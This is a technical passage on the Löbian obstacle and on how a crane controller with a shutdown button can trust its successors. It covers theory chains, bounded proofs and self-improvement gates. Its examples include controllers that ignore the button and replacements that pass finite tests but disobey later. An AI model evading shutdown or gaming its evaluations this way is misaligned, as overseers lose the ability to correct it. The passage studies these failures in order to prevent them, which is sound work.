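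When A only needs to guarantee S, it can easily avoid this problem by asking the office machine to prove one tick more than necessary, S(9+κ) instead of S(8+κ). The announcement then gives A what it needs when κ is above zero, and A can check the case κ = 0 for itself. For an ordinary lift, the extra tick requires nothing more, because the invariant that protects S covers every tick. If the announcement is about installing a successor at tick 8, the successor's first action has to be delayed. A successor that can't act before tick 10 proves S(10+κ), from which the office machine can derive S(9+κ). Each further layer of second-hand proof adds another tick of delay, which causes little trouble in a container yard.

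## Theories that trust successors but hold false or weaker beliefs

A controller that uses Tκ can trust its successors forever, but it needs an extra number that corresponds to nothing in the yard. An older design by Marcello Herreshoff avoids that number by giving each generation its own theory, which proves the full soundness schema for the next generation's theory. An endless chain of this kind must contain false theorems. In Herreshoff's chain, every theory proves that the usual axioms of set theory are contradictory, but this does not affect the controller's proofs about the button.

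### Trust that depends on set theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's earlier sequence, in which each theory had the soundness of the next as an axiom, was inconsistent. The repair is to attach a condition to the axiom. Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA), let ZFC be the usual axioms of set theory, and write Clear(n) for "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The theory T−n consists of T and, for every φ, the axiom

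Clear(n) → (if T−(n+1) proves φ, then φ)

As with the soundness schema, there is a version with variables. Clear(n) can be checked mechanically for any particular n. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, every check succeeds. T−0 then proves Clear(0) and trusts T−1, T−1 proves Clear(1) and trusts T−2, and so on. Controllers in generation n reason in T−n, which is never weaker than T.

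The earlier sequence failed because T₀ could turn its own proofs into proofs in T₁ by raising every index by one. Raising the indices now turns Clear(n) into Clear(n+1), so T−0 can rely on this conversion in general only if it can prove that Clear(n) holds for every n. That is Con(ZFC), which T−0 can't prove.

The proof that T−0 is consistent is easiest to follow inside ZFC, which can define truth for sentences about whole numbers:

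1. Suppose that T−0 proves 0 = 1. The axioms of PA are true, so one of the added axioms must be false. A conditional is false only if its condition holds and its conclusion fails, so Clear(0) is true and T−1 proves some false φ.
2. Since T−1 has a false theorem, one of its added axioms is false too. So Clear(1) is true and T−2 has a false theorem. The same step works for every n.
3. Clear(n) is therefore true for every n, which means that ZFC is consistent.
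4. A proof of 0 = 1 in T−0 would be a finite object that ZFC could check. ZFC could then go through steps 1 to 3 and prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, so is T−0. The later theories are consistent too, because T−0 proves everything they prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff carry out the argument in a weaker theory, arithmetic with an added symbol for truth.

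### A contradiction that always lies ahead

T−0 not only fails to prove Con(ZFC) but refutes it. To see why, let Uₙ be T−n with Con(ZFC) added as an axiom.

1. Uₙ proves Clear(n), so it trusts T−(n+1). If T−(n+1) refuted Con(ZFC), then Con(ZFC) would be false, but Uₙ has it as an axiom. So Uₙ proves that T−(n+1) doesn't refute Con(ZFC), which means that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can verify this for all n at once.
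2. Let E be the statement "at least one of the theories Uₘ is consistent". Reason in PA + E and take a consistent Uₘ. By step 1, Uₘ proves that the next theory is consistent, so it proves E. It therefore proves everything that PA + E proves, and since Uₘ is consistent, PA + E is consistent.
3. PA + E has just proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes E.
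4. U₀ proves that U₁ is consistent, so it proves E. It also contains PA, which refutes E. So U₀ is inconsistent, which means that T−0 refutes Con(ZFC).

The last step works for every T−n. Each theory proves that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory, but for any particular number, it can also prove that the number does not encode one. The condition for trust would fail at the generation whose number encodes the contradiction. Every controller, including the millionth, therefore expects its line of trusted successors to end at some later generation.

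Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes the T−n theories as consistent but unsound. Consistency is enough for S, because S is a Π1 statement. A consistent theory can prove false Σ1 statements, and the false theorem is one of these, since it has the form "some number passes the check". But all of a consistent theory's Π1 theorems are true, because a failed check would refute any false one. So if ZFC is consistent and a controller proves in T−12 that lowering the hook is safe, then it is safe. Herreshoff's design has no suspend button, so applying it to S is an inference, but that inference relies only on S's logical form.

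The false belief can also cause mistakes that don't violate S. Suppose that A ranks safe actions by how many containers it can prove they will move. One plan is to leave the crane idle until a search finds a contradiction in ZFC, and then to move a million containers. T−0 proves that this plan moves a million containers, so A may choose it over plans that would actually move containers, and never lift anything again. A will also reject a controller that disobeys the button only after finding a contradiction in ZFC, although that controller would always obey.

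### Waiting for a later self to do the job

Unlike Tκ, T−n doesn't protect an agent from the procrastination paradox, in which the agent puts off a task forever. Yudkowsky described the paradox in a 2013 technical report. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent is supposed to press a button at some time, no matter when.

The earlier controller has to set down a load at some tick and waits whenever it can prove that the load will come down anyway. At tick n it reasons in T−n. If it waits, then at the next tick it will either lower the load or have a proof in T−(n+1) that the load will come down later. The controller can trust that proof because Clear(n) is provable, so it waits. This holds for every n, so the load never comes down, and "the load comes down at some tick" is another false Σ1 theorem of these theories.

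A contributor to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum discussion, objects that the reasoning has no base case. Each agent passes the job to the next, but nothing shows that the chain ends with an agent that does it. If the chain must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent chose successors that count down to a last one, some agent presses the button. The objection is correct, and it explains why a founder that starts from T+12 doesn't have the problem. With T−n, however, a false belief takes the place of the missing base case. T−n proves that trust runs out at some generation, where a controller would have no successor to rely on, so the controller waits for that generation even though it never comes.

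Any design that removes the Löbian obstacle could bring the paradox back, because the paradox is more than a quirk of formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and that versions of it caused trouble for two different attempts to avoid the obstacle.

The rule "after a press, the family eventually stops" has the same weakness. Someone presses the button while A is halfway through a stack. A reasons that it may place one more container, because at the next tick it will either stop or have proved that it stops later. No log ever contains evidence against this reasoning, and A finishes the stack and starts another.

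With the two-tick deadline, even the first postponement fails. If the press comes at tick p, a plan that has A running at p+2 violates S, and T−n can prove this with a simulation of three or four ticks. Since T−n is consistent, it can't also prove that the plan is safe. A later controller's promises don't help, because they concern ticks after the deadline.

### An endless chain with only true theorems

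For a Π1 property such as S, the designers can also avoid the false belief. Fallenstein's note, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, describes a chain that he and Paul Christiano constructed by weakening the added axiom. The theory Fₙ is PA with the single axiom

Clear(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁)

Fₙ proves Clear(n) by checking the number n, so it proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. It can therefore trust Fₙ₊₁ on every Π1 statement, and a controller that uses Fₙ can install one that uses Fₙ₊₁. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. S in a known yard has the same form.

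The consistency proof starts from the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent and takes n to be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition in Fₙ is then false, so Fₙ proves only what PA proves. The theory before it is PA + Con(PA), the one before that adds the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on back to F₀. Under this assumption, the chain is the finite countdown of consistency statements described earlier, and ZFC proves that every theory in it is consistent. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, F₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if F₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If F₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this, and so would prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent.

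Hence F₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it, because if Fₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Fₙ would prove both that Fₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Since every Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, each added axiom is true.

Controllers in this chain also set the load down. "The load comes down at some tick" isn't a Π1 statement, so a controller can't trust its successor's proof of it and has no reason to wait.

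The designers still have to assume that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein mentions a variant in which Clear(n) refers to proofs in F₀ instead of ZFC. For this variant, it is enough to believe that every theory in the countdown starting from PA is consistent. Each successor also loses one theorem, the consistency of its own theory. But this loss is limited, because the ordinals that logicians use to measure a theory's strength can't keep decreasing forever. From some generation onwards, all the theories have the same strength by that measure.

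Fallenstein and Soares use the chain for performance as well as safety. Suppose each tick's work earns the yard a score between 0 and 1, and later ticks count for less, so that the total over all time is finite. A wants to know that its new plan will score at least as much in total as its default plan. If this is false, a finite calculation will show it, because at some tick the new plan will fall short of what the default has already earned even if it gets a perfect score from then on. The claim is therefore Π1, provided that a program can compute the scores, the weights and the sum of the weights as exact fractions. A can pass on a standard of performance along with S, so trust on Π1 statements isn't limited to prohibitions. The drawback is that distant ticks count for very little. If each tick counts for 1 percent less than the one before, a tick a thousand ticks away has less than a ten-thousandth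 of the weight of the present one.

So the sound chain offers everything for S that T−n does, with fewer drawbacks. T−n's full trust helps only with goals that have no deadline and no discounting, which are the goals that the paradox affects.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a weaker form of trust in a 2013 paper. In it, an agent that learns of a proof of φ concludes that φ is "assertible", not that φ is true. "Assertible" means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory.

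As(φ) means "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms let As apply to sentences that contain As. An agent may infer As(φ) from φ, a rule Weaver calls capture. It may also infer As(ψ) from As(φ → ψ) and As(φ). If every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. The agent has no general rule for inferring φ from As(φ). Weaver argues that accepting such a rule would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that rely on the rule itself.

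The logic is also intuitionistic, so "φ or not φ" isn't automatically available for sentences about assertibility. A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why. If L holds, then L isn't assertible, but capture makes it assertible. So L is false, and the agent can prove this. If the agent could also infer L from As(L), it would conclude that L isn't assertible, which is equivalent to L, and the theory would be inconsistent. If it could assume "L is assertible or L is not assertible", it could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Without either principle, the argument shows only that L is false.

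Let W be the base theory T with the new symbol, these axioms, and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. W proves, as a single sentence, that everything W proves is assertible. The proof is by induction on the lines of an arbitrary W-proof, since each axiom is assertible and each inference from assertible lines gives another assertible line. W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the agent can't conclude from it that W is consistent.

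Weaver then changes the criterion of action so that As(φ) permits any action that φ permits. This solves his puzzle about the machine and its assistant, because when the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine can infer As(φ) and act without fetching the proof. The new rule also handles the machine that had proved "φ, or T proves φ", since either half makes φ assertible. It handles the quantifier puzzle too, because a proof that every case is provable now makes the general statement assertible.

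For S, the rule has a drawback that the T−n theories don't have, because it needs T's axioms to be true, not just consistent. Weaver proves that if they are true, W never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or such a sentence with any number of As in front. His example of a consistent T for which this fails is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. W then proves As(0 = 1), from which it can derive As(φ) for every φ, so under the new rule A could install a controller that never reads the button. In a design where controllers act only on proofs of Safe(b) itself, the same false axiom wouldn't cause this failure, because the theory is consistent.

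Weaver acknowledges that delegation is harder than using an assistant, because A must approve whatever B might later decide. He first suggests letting B think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. If B could not act, it would only make suggestions from inside a sandbox, and A would still have to carry out every action.

His second suggestion returns to the problem that B's use of a criterion always adds one more layer to what A can conclude. He adds an endless list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one greater than the next. A must prove that its action makes S assertible κ₁ times over, meaning with κ₁ copies of As in front, and B must prove the same with κ₂. The argument for installing B is then short:

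1. If B takes action b, W proves "if B takes b, then S is assertible κ₂ times over".
2. Whatever W proves is assertible, so this conditional is assertible.
3. By capture, "B takes b" is assertible as well. So "S is assertible κ₂ times over" is assertible.
4. That makes κ₂ + 1 layers, which is κ₁, so A's criterion holds.

Weaver must also assume that B will act, or that failing to find an action is acceptable. This assumption holds for S, since an idle controller complies.

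No list of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, so the κs can't all be ordinary numbers. But a proof is finite and can mention only finitely many of them, which is why the axioms don't lead to a contradiction. For the same reason, the engineers can read κ₁ in any given proof as some large ordinary number. If T's axioms are true and Weaver's theorem also holds for the enlarged theory, which he assumes without proof, the engineers can conclude that S holds. A can conclude only that S is assertible κ₁ times over.

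There seems to be no published rebuttal of the proposal, and Weaver makes the frankest criticism. He calls his formal system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He says much the same of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions, and doubts that the problem, as they pose it, has a standard solution. He may be right about full goals, but for S alone the chain Fₙ gives A an ordinary proof of an ordinary statement.

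### Logics without one of Löb's premises

The proof of Löb's theorem uses necessitation, axiom K, axiom 4 and a self-referential sentence. Removing any one of them blocks the proof as written, but some removals also leave the agent unusable.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* removes axiom 4, which for belief says that if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. The paper presents two logics of knowledge and belief that drop the axiom for both and put milder conditions on belief in its place. In the stronger logic, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. In the weaker logic, only the agent's knowledge must not rule this out. The paper rejects the stronger condition that an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because that condition would bring axiom 4 back.

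A controller with such beliefs loses some of its ability to predict its own actions. Suppose it lowers the hook whenever it believes that doing so is safe. It may believe that lowering the hook is safe without believing that it has this belief, and then it can't work out that it is about to lower the hook.

Dropping axiom 4 also doesn't make the knowledge half of these logics safe. Both logics keep the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ" and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Together these recreate the paradox about flying cranes without axiom 4, using a sentence L equivalent to "if the agent knows L, then cranes can fly". The axiom yields a proof of L, so by the rule the agent knows L, and therefore cranes can fly. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind, about a "knower", in 1960. The paper on these logics supports its claim of safety with small models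 in which axiom 4 and Löb's theorem fail, but those models don't have to contain sentences like L. An agent that used the full logic with such sentences could prove that every action is safe, including installing a controller with no button.

The belief half doesn't have this problem, because its axioms don't include "if the agent believes φ, then φ". Without that axiom, though, A can't get from "B believes that lowering the hook is safe" to "lowering the hook is safe", which is the step A needed. A proof-based agent also can't drop axiom 4, because any theory with enough arithmetic to follow proof checking satisfies it.

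An agent can also give up knowledge of its own code. *Self-referential theories* (2020) recounts a result from epistemology that an idealized, truthful machine with arithmetic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and which code it runs. William Reinhardt conjectured and Timothy Carlson proved that the machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which. This is little use to A, which knows B's code because it wrote B. If B were an exact copy, A would learn its own code as soon as it recognized the copy, so a controller that trusts itself in this way couldn't knowingly install a copy of itself as its standby.

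The logician Dan Willard went further and weakened arithmetic itself. His self-verifying theories prove their own consistency, at least for a restricted format of proof called semantic tableaux. They can prove that 6 times 7 is 42, but not that every two numbers have a product, so Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to them.

Multiplication matters because theories represent proofs and other texts as numbers. Joining two texts end to end gives a number about as large as the product of their numbers. A theory that can't prove that products always exist therefore can't prove that any two proofs can be joined, and joining proofs is the usual way to justify axiom K.

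Willard's theories can include any true Π1 statement as an extra axiom and remain consistent, so the designers could add the crane's invariant directly. But A would still have trouble trusting B. The argument that B's Π1 theorems are true if B is consistent works by turning the log of a violation into a proof that the action was unsafe. That proof is much longer than the log, and a theory of this kind can't guarantee that a number large enough to encode it exists. So A could prove that B will never derive 0 = 1 and still be unable to conclude, at least by this argument, that what B proves about the button is true. This is an inference about A and B, since Willard's results concern single theories, not successors.

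Other researchers have discussed tiling agents that use a paraconsistent logic, one in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence. The proposal builds on the philosopher Graham Priest's 1979 logic of paradox, in which a sentence can be both true and false. The agent's theory can then contain a principle that links each sentence to the claim that it is true, so a parent can accept what its successor proves. But modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and "φ implies ψ" to ψ, fails in general. If φ is both true and false and ψ is only false, then φ counts as true, and "φ implies ψ" also counts as true because φ is false, but ψ doesn't. The proof of Löb's theorem uses modus ponens repeatedly, and the proposer suggested this rule as one possible point where the proof fails, but didn't settle the question.

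For S, a paraconsistent theory is the worst of these options. The T−n theories were safe to use because a false proof of Safe(b), together with the log of the violation, would have made them inconsistent. A paraconsistent theory can contain both the proof and its refutation. A might prove both that installing a buttonless controller is safe and that it is unsafe, then install it because of the first proof. A could be allowed to act only if no proof of the opposite exists, but one participant in the discussion suspected that this would bring back many of the old difficulties, since A would have to establish that its theory doesn't contradict itself about the action.

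## Provers with limited proof length and checks over a limited time

The designs so far allow proofs of any length. But a controller has to read a proof before acting on it, and a proof of a trillion symbols fills about a terabyte. So suppose B's checker rejects every proof longer than n symbols. A and B can then both reason in T, and A can still prove that B's conclusions about the button are true, as long as A may use longer proofs than B.

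### No contradiction within n symbols

□ₙφ means "T proves φ in at most n symbols", and Conₙ means "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1". A consistent T doesn't prove Con(T), which covers infinitely many proofs. But for any particular n, T can prove Conₙ by checking a finite list of texts. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that even a very weak theory can do this, but that the list grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

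Much shorter proofs of Conₙ exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds on their length. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that every proof of Conₙ in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial in n is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is for Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms of set theory and many theories with finitely many axioms. For the theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák also studied proofs that can name an object after proving that it exists. The shortest such proof of Conₙ has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n.

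The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. It uses a sentence that says it has no proof in T of at most n symbols. If the sentence had such a proof, T could check that proof and refute the sentence, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and its shortest proof is longer than n symbols. T can derive the sentence in a few lines from the statement that no proof of a contradiction exists up to a somewhat larger length, so that statement can't have a very short proof either.

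The upper bound is more useful to A, because of how the proof works. T can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given depth of nesting, and a proof of n symbols has no room for deeper ones. Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) gives the construction:

1. Write down a definition of truth for formulas of depth at most n.
2. Prove that T's axioms of that depth are true, and that each rule of inference leads from true formulas to true formulas.
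3. Let H(x) be "every formula in a proof of at most x symbols is true". Prove H(0), then derive H(1) from it, and continue up to H(n).
4. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, no proof of at most n symbols ends in it.

The total length is polynomial in n. Besides consistency, Step 3 shows that whatever T proves in n symbols is true, so A can prove in T, for every action b at once, that □ₙSafe(b) → Safe(b).

### A parent with a larger budget

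That is step 3 of A's original argument for B, so A can install B. A needs no new axiom for this. It also doesn't have to search for the proof, because a short program can write out Pudlák's construction for any n.

Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument, because line 10 of its proof can fail when proof length is limited. In that line, T goes from having proved the self-referential sentence L to proving that L has a proof. With the limit, L's proof would have to fit into n symbols. But L's proof contains the proof that B is trustworthy, so line 10 fails if that part alone takes more than n symbols.

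The drawback is that the limit on proof length shrinks with each successor. Suppose that A needs 10n symbols to prove that it can trust a successor limited to proofs of n symbols. The factor of ten is invented, but linear growth is consistent with Pudlák's best bound. The table compares this case with one where A needs n² symbols, for a founder that can use proofs of 10¹² symbols.

| Generation | Budget if trust costs 10n | Budget if trust costs n² |
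|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 1 | 10¹¹ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁹ | about 30 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | none |

If a useful proof about a new program takes at least a million symbols, the line lasts for six replacements with linear overhead and for one with quadratic overhead. Twenty replacements with linear overhead would require a founder that can read 10²⁶ symbols. The chains of theories were far easier to extend, because going from T+12 to T+1,000,000 only takes a longer label.

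An extra axiom also makes the proof needed for trust much shorter. A parent that has Con(T) as an axiom gets Conₙ by substituting n, and Pudlák points out that this takes only about log n symbols. For n = 10¹², n has 40 binary digits. The founder can therefore justify trust in its successor with either a stronger assumption or a very long proof.

The same bounds give an example of the situation Weaver's machine was in, where it had a short proof that some astronomically long proof exists. Let f be a fast-growing function that T can prove is computable for every input. *The Lengths of Proofs* shows that T can prove in about log n symbols that there is a proof of "T is consistent up to f(n) symbols", but that the proof itself has at least a fixed power of f(n) symbols.

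Limiting proof length also lets a parent that reasons in T accept some successors it had to reject before. One is the controller that obeys the button unless it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If its search stops at n symbols, T proves that it always obeys, because T proves Conₙ.

A parent can even trust a successor whose theory is stronger than its own, though only for a limited time. Suppose B reasons in a consistent theory U that proves Con(T). For any n, T can still prove that U has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols, by checking every text up to that length. Pudlák conjectures that in such cases no polynomial in n bounds the length of T's proofs, and a proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP. Freund and Pakhomov found a natural theory a little stronger than PA for which polynomial-length proofs do exist. The theory is PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of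 Con(PA) that PA still can't prove.

A can't use the truth construction for such a successor, because it can't prove that the extra axiom is true. It can rely only on U having no proof of a contradiction up to some length. If B wrongly proves an action safe, the log of the violation again yields a contradiction in U, and a longer log yields a longer contradiction. A can rule out the violation if the contradiction is within the length limit. But a violation after a million ticks may yield a contradiction that exceeds the limit, so A can guarantee S only up to some tick.

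### One budget for both controllers

The yard's engineers would prefer not to hand each new controller a tenth of the old one's budget. They would like A and B to share a budget k, and they would like a general argument for trusting B that works for every k, since such an argument would cost A hardly anything. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a theorem that rules this out. Let p(k) be any statement about a number k, and suppose T proves

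for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If T had the general argument, we could take p(k) to be "installing a k-symbol prover that never reads the button is safe", and T would prove this for all large k. But T can also refute it by tracing such a controller for a few ticks after a button press, so T would be inconsistent.

A length limit blocked Löb's argument for the shrinking budgets, but here the argument still works for large k. In Critch's version, L depends on k, and T proves "L(k) holds for every k above a threshold" in a single proof of fixed length. Proving L for k = 10¹² takes one more line containing that number, which adds about 40 binary digits and some fixed overhead. L's proof therefore grows like log k while the budget grows like k, so for large k the proof fits within the budget and line 10 holds.

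Critch assumes that if φ has a proof of k symbols, T can prove in at most E(k) symbols that such a proof exists, for some function E. The theorem also holds for limits on proof length other than k itself, as long as they grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be linear for real theorem provers, because one can encode a proof as a number of about the same length, and checking a line mostly means comparing strings. The proof system must also allow abbreviations and a compact notation for numbers.

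The effect can be helpful in other settings. Critch considers two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate. For large k both searches succeed, although one would expect them to fail because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives an example where the effect is unwelcome. A program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When it plays against a copy of itself, both copies find such a proof and defect.

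Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the assumptions about proof growth with proofs. They use one system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and verify the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. They show that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16, without needing abbreviations. A polynomial is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, so the result still grows more slowly than k. Proving this bound took 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines. AI models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked all of it.

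The weaker bound requires a larger k. Even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The verified bound therefore leaves open whether the effect occurs at a budget of 10¹². If E is linear, as Critch expects, the effect should occur at much smaller budgets.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that A could use a long proof for its own budget k, since it doesn't need an argument for every k. If that proof were much shorter than k, L's proof would fit into the budget and Löb's argument would apply again. Pudlák's construction gives a proof, but it may take several times k symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether T can prove Conₖ in about k symbols. So it is unknown whether a parent could just barely trust a successor with the same budget.

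However, there are obedient controllers that a parent with the same budget cannot approve. One example is controller X, adapted from a program that Duclaux and colleagues use. In its idle time, X searches all texts of up to k symbols for a proof in T that installing X is safe. It obeys the button while it searches, and if it finds a proof, it ignores the button from then on. If such a proof existed, X would eventually find it and disobey, and T could prove this by tracing X, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists and X obeys forever, but no parent limited to k symbols can approve it. A parent with a large enough budget can, because T can check every text X searches and show that none is such a proof.

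### What undecidability rules out

X does the opposite of what its approver concludes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use the same trick against approvers of every kind, including those that never prove anything, such as test suites and AI reviewers. Their "gate" is any program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the current program. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. A replacement is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program.

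No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose a program's score is its output, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement q runs the gate on its own text, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. (A standard theorem of computability lets a program refer to its own text.) The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects an improvement.

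Easier versions of the task are impossible too. Suppose the gate may read the code of the generator that proposes programs, and only has to return one improvement whenever the list contains any. A generator can then propose a program that scores 0 exactly when the gate picks it. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help either. If such a gate always halts and is wrong with probability at most one third, a second program can run it on every possible sequence of flips and return the more likely answer. That program would be a gate that never errs and never flips a coin, which the first result rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret stops an outsider from writing q, but q still exists. These results don't cover a gate that asks a person for a decision, because it doesn't compute its answer alone.

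People easily confuse undecidability with the Löbian obstacle because both proofs use self-reference. Undecidability concerns judging all programs with a single procedure, while the Löbian obstacle can arise over one program, such as an exact copy of the parent. Stronger axioms remove the obstacle for a given successor, since a parent with T+1 can install a controller that uses T, but no choice of axioms makes a gate that sorts all programs correctly. The shutdown gate that compares text avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it rejects an obedient controller whose text differs by one extra space.

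Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof-based parent, because such a parent doesn't have to accept every good successor. Moser and colleagues make the same point about gates that require a proof. If the proof system is sound, such a gate accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A program can list every pair of programs for which a proof of improvement exists, but not every true improvement, because a program may score 0 by running forever, and no finite computation can confirm that in general.

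Undecidability and Löb's theorem both force A to reject some good successors, but Löb's theorem matters more to the yard. The good successors that A rejects because of undecidability are contrived, like the ones in Pérez-Acle's simulations. Because of Löb's theorem, A also has to reject controllers that the yard would want, which reason as well as A does and decide by the same rule.

### Tests that stop at a certain tick

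Moser and colleagues also show how to recover both guarantees. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within m steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each of which the generator must produce within a time limit. The gate can then simulate every proposal for m steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program, if any does. The trick with q no longer works because the gate takes more than m steps to run, so a program that runs the gate times out and scores 0.

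But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements that all pass the gate while the true score falls. For example, a program that solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to count, has a measured score of 0 and a true score of 10. Each replacement solves one more task within the limit and gets one more task wrong. After five replacements, the program solves five tasks in time and fails the other five, so the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. None of these programs runs the gate or reacts to it.

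A limit on time restricts S much more seriously than a limit on proof length does. The invariant for the shutdown flag takes a page to prove and covers every tick, whereas a test of m ticks establishes only S(m).

The ten-task example doesn't carry over directly to S, because a controller that stops after the two-tick deadline has failed, rather than succeeded slowly. But a test can miss a violation that happens after the test ends. Suppose the yard tests each new controller for 1,000 simulated ticks and installs it if it obeys throughout and moves more containers than the current one. The first controller obeys forever. Its replacement obeys until tick 9,000 after it starts, the next one until tick 8,000, and so on down to tick 2,000. Each moves one more container during the test than the one before, so the yard installs all of them and its records show steady progress.

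Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger limit, and they leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule. In the yard, a test of 10,000 ticks would expose all of these replacements. Repeating the test works better for S than for scores in general, because a controller that will disobey at tick 9,000 still obeys at tick 500. If the simulation runs faster than the yard and always stays well ahead of it, the operators learn of the violation while the button still works, and they can press it and replace the controller.

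That only works if the simulation covers whatever triggers the violation. Moser and colleagues extend their method to programs that interact with an environment, if the possible observations, the number of steps and the computation at each step are limited. The gate then has to check the controller against every possible sequence of observations. If a controller observes only whether the button is pressed at each tick, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences over 1,000 ticks, or about 10³⁰¹. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so a controller that disobeys after one particular pattern of presses will almost certainly pass.

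A fixed limit also gives a controller a definite tick to wait for, which the unspecified κ in Tκ does not.

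## Successors trusted with high probability instead of proof

A's designers could relax the criterion of action, just as engineers accept a brake if its failure is sufficiently unlikely. Instead of proving "if A takes this action, S holds", A would have to assign that statement a probability of at least 0.99. B would use the same criterion, and the goal is for A to conclude that B's actions are probably safe because B will have judged them probably safe. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This meant that this kind of trust might be possible, but Armstrong didn't prove a tiling result.

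### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

Löb's theorem has a close relative in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that an expressive formal language can't define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around it, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their language has no symbol for its own truth, but it does have a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to the language's sentences. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, the system satisfies

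if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In words, if the system assigns φ a probability strictly between two numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between them. Its beliefs about its own probabilities are therefore accurate to within any positive margin, but need not be exact.

The sentence "you assign me a probability of less than 30 percent" shows why the last bit of precision has to go. Call it G, so that G is equivalent to P(G) < 0.3. There are three cases:

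- Suppose P(G) is 0.29. This lies strictly between 0.28 and 0.3, so the system is certain that P(G) is below 0.3. That is what G states, so P(G) should be 1.
- Suppose P(G) is 0.31. The system is then certain that P(G) is above 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) should be 0.
- Suppose P(G) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower margin around 0.3, but the condition doesn't settle on which side of 0.3 it lies. The system can give a probability of 0.3 to "just below" and 0.7 to the alternative. G then has probability 0.3, as it should.

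If the system assigned probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3, it would have to assign probability 0 to G, and the contradiction would return. A fixed-point theorem from topology shows that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once, but it doesn't give a way to compute them.

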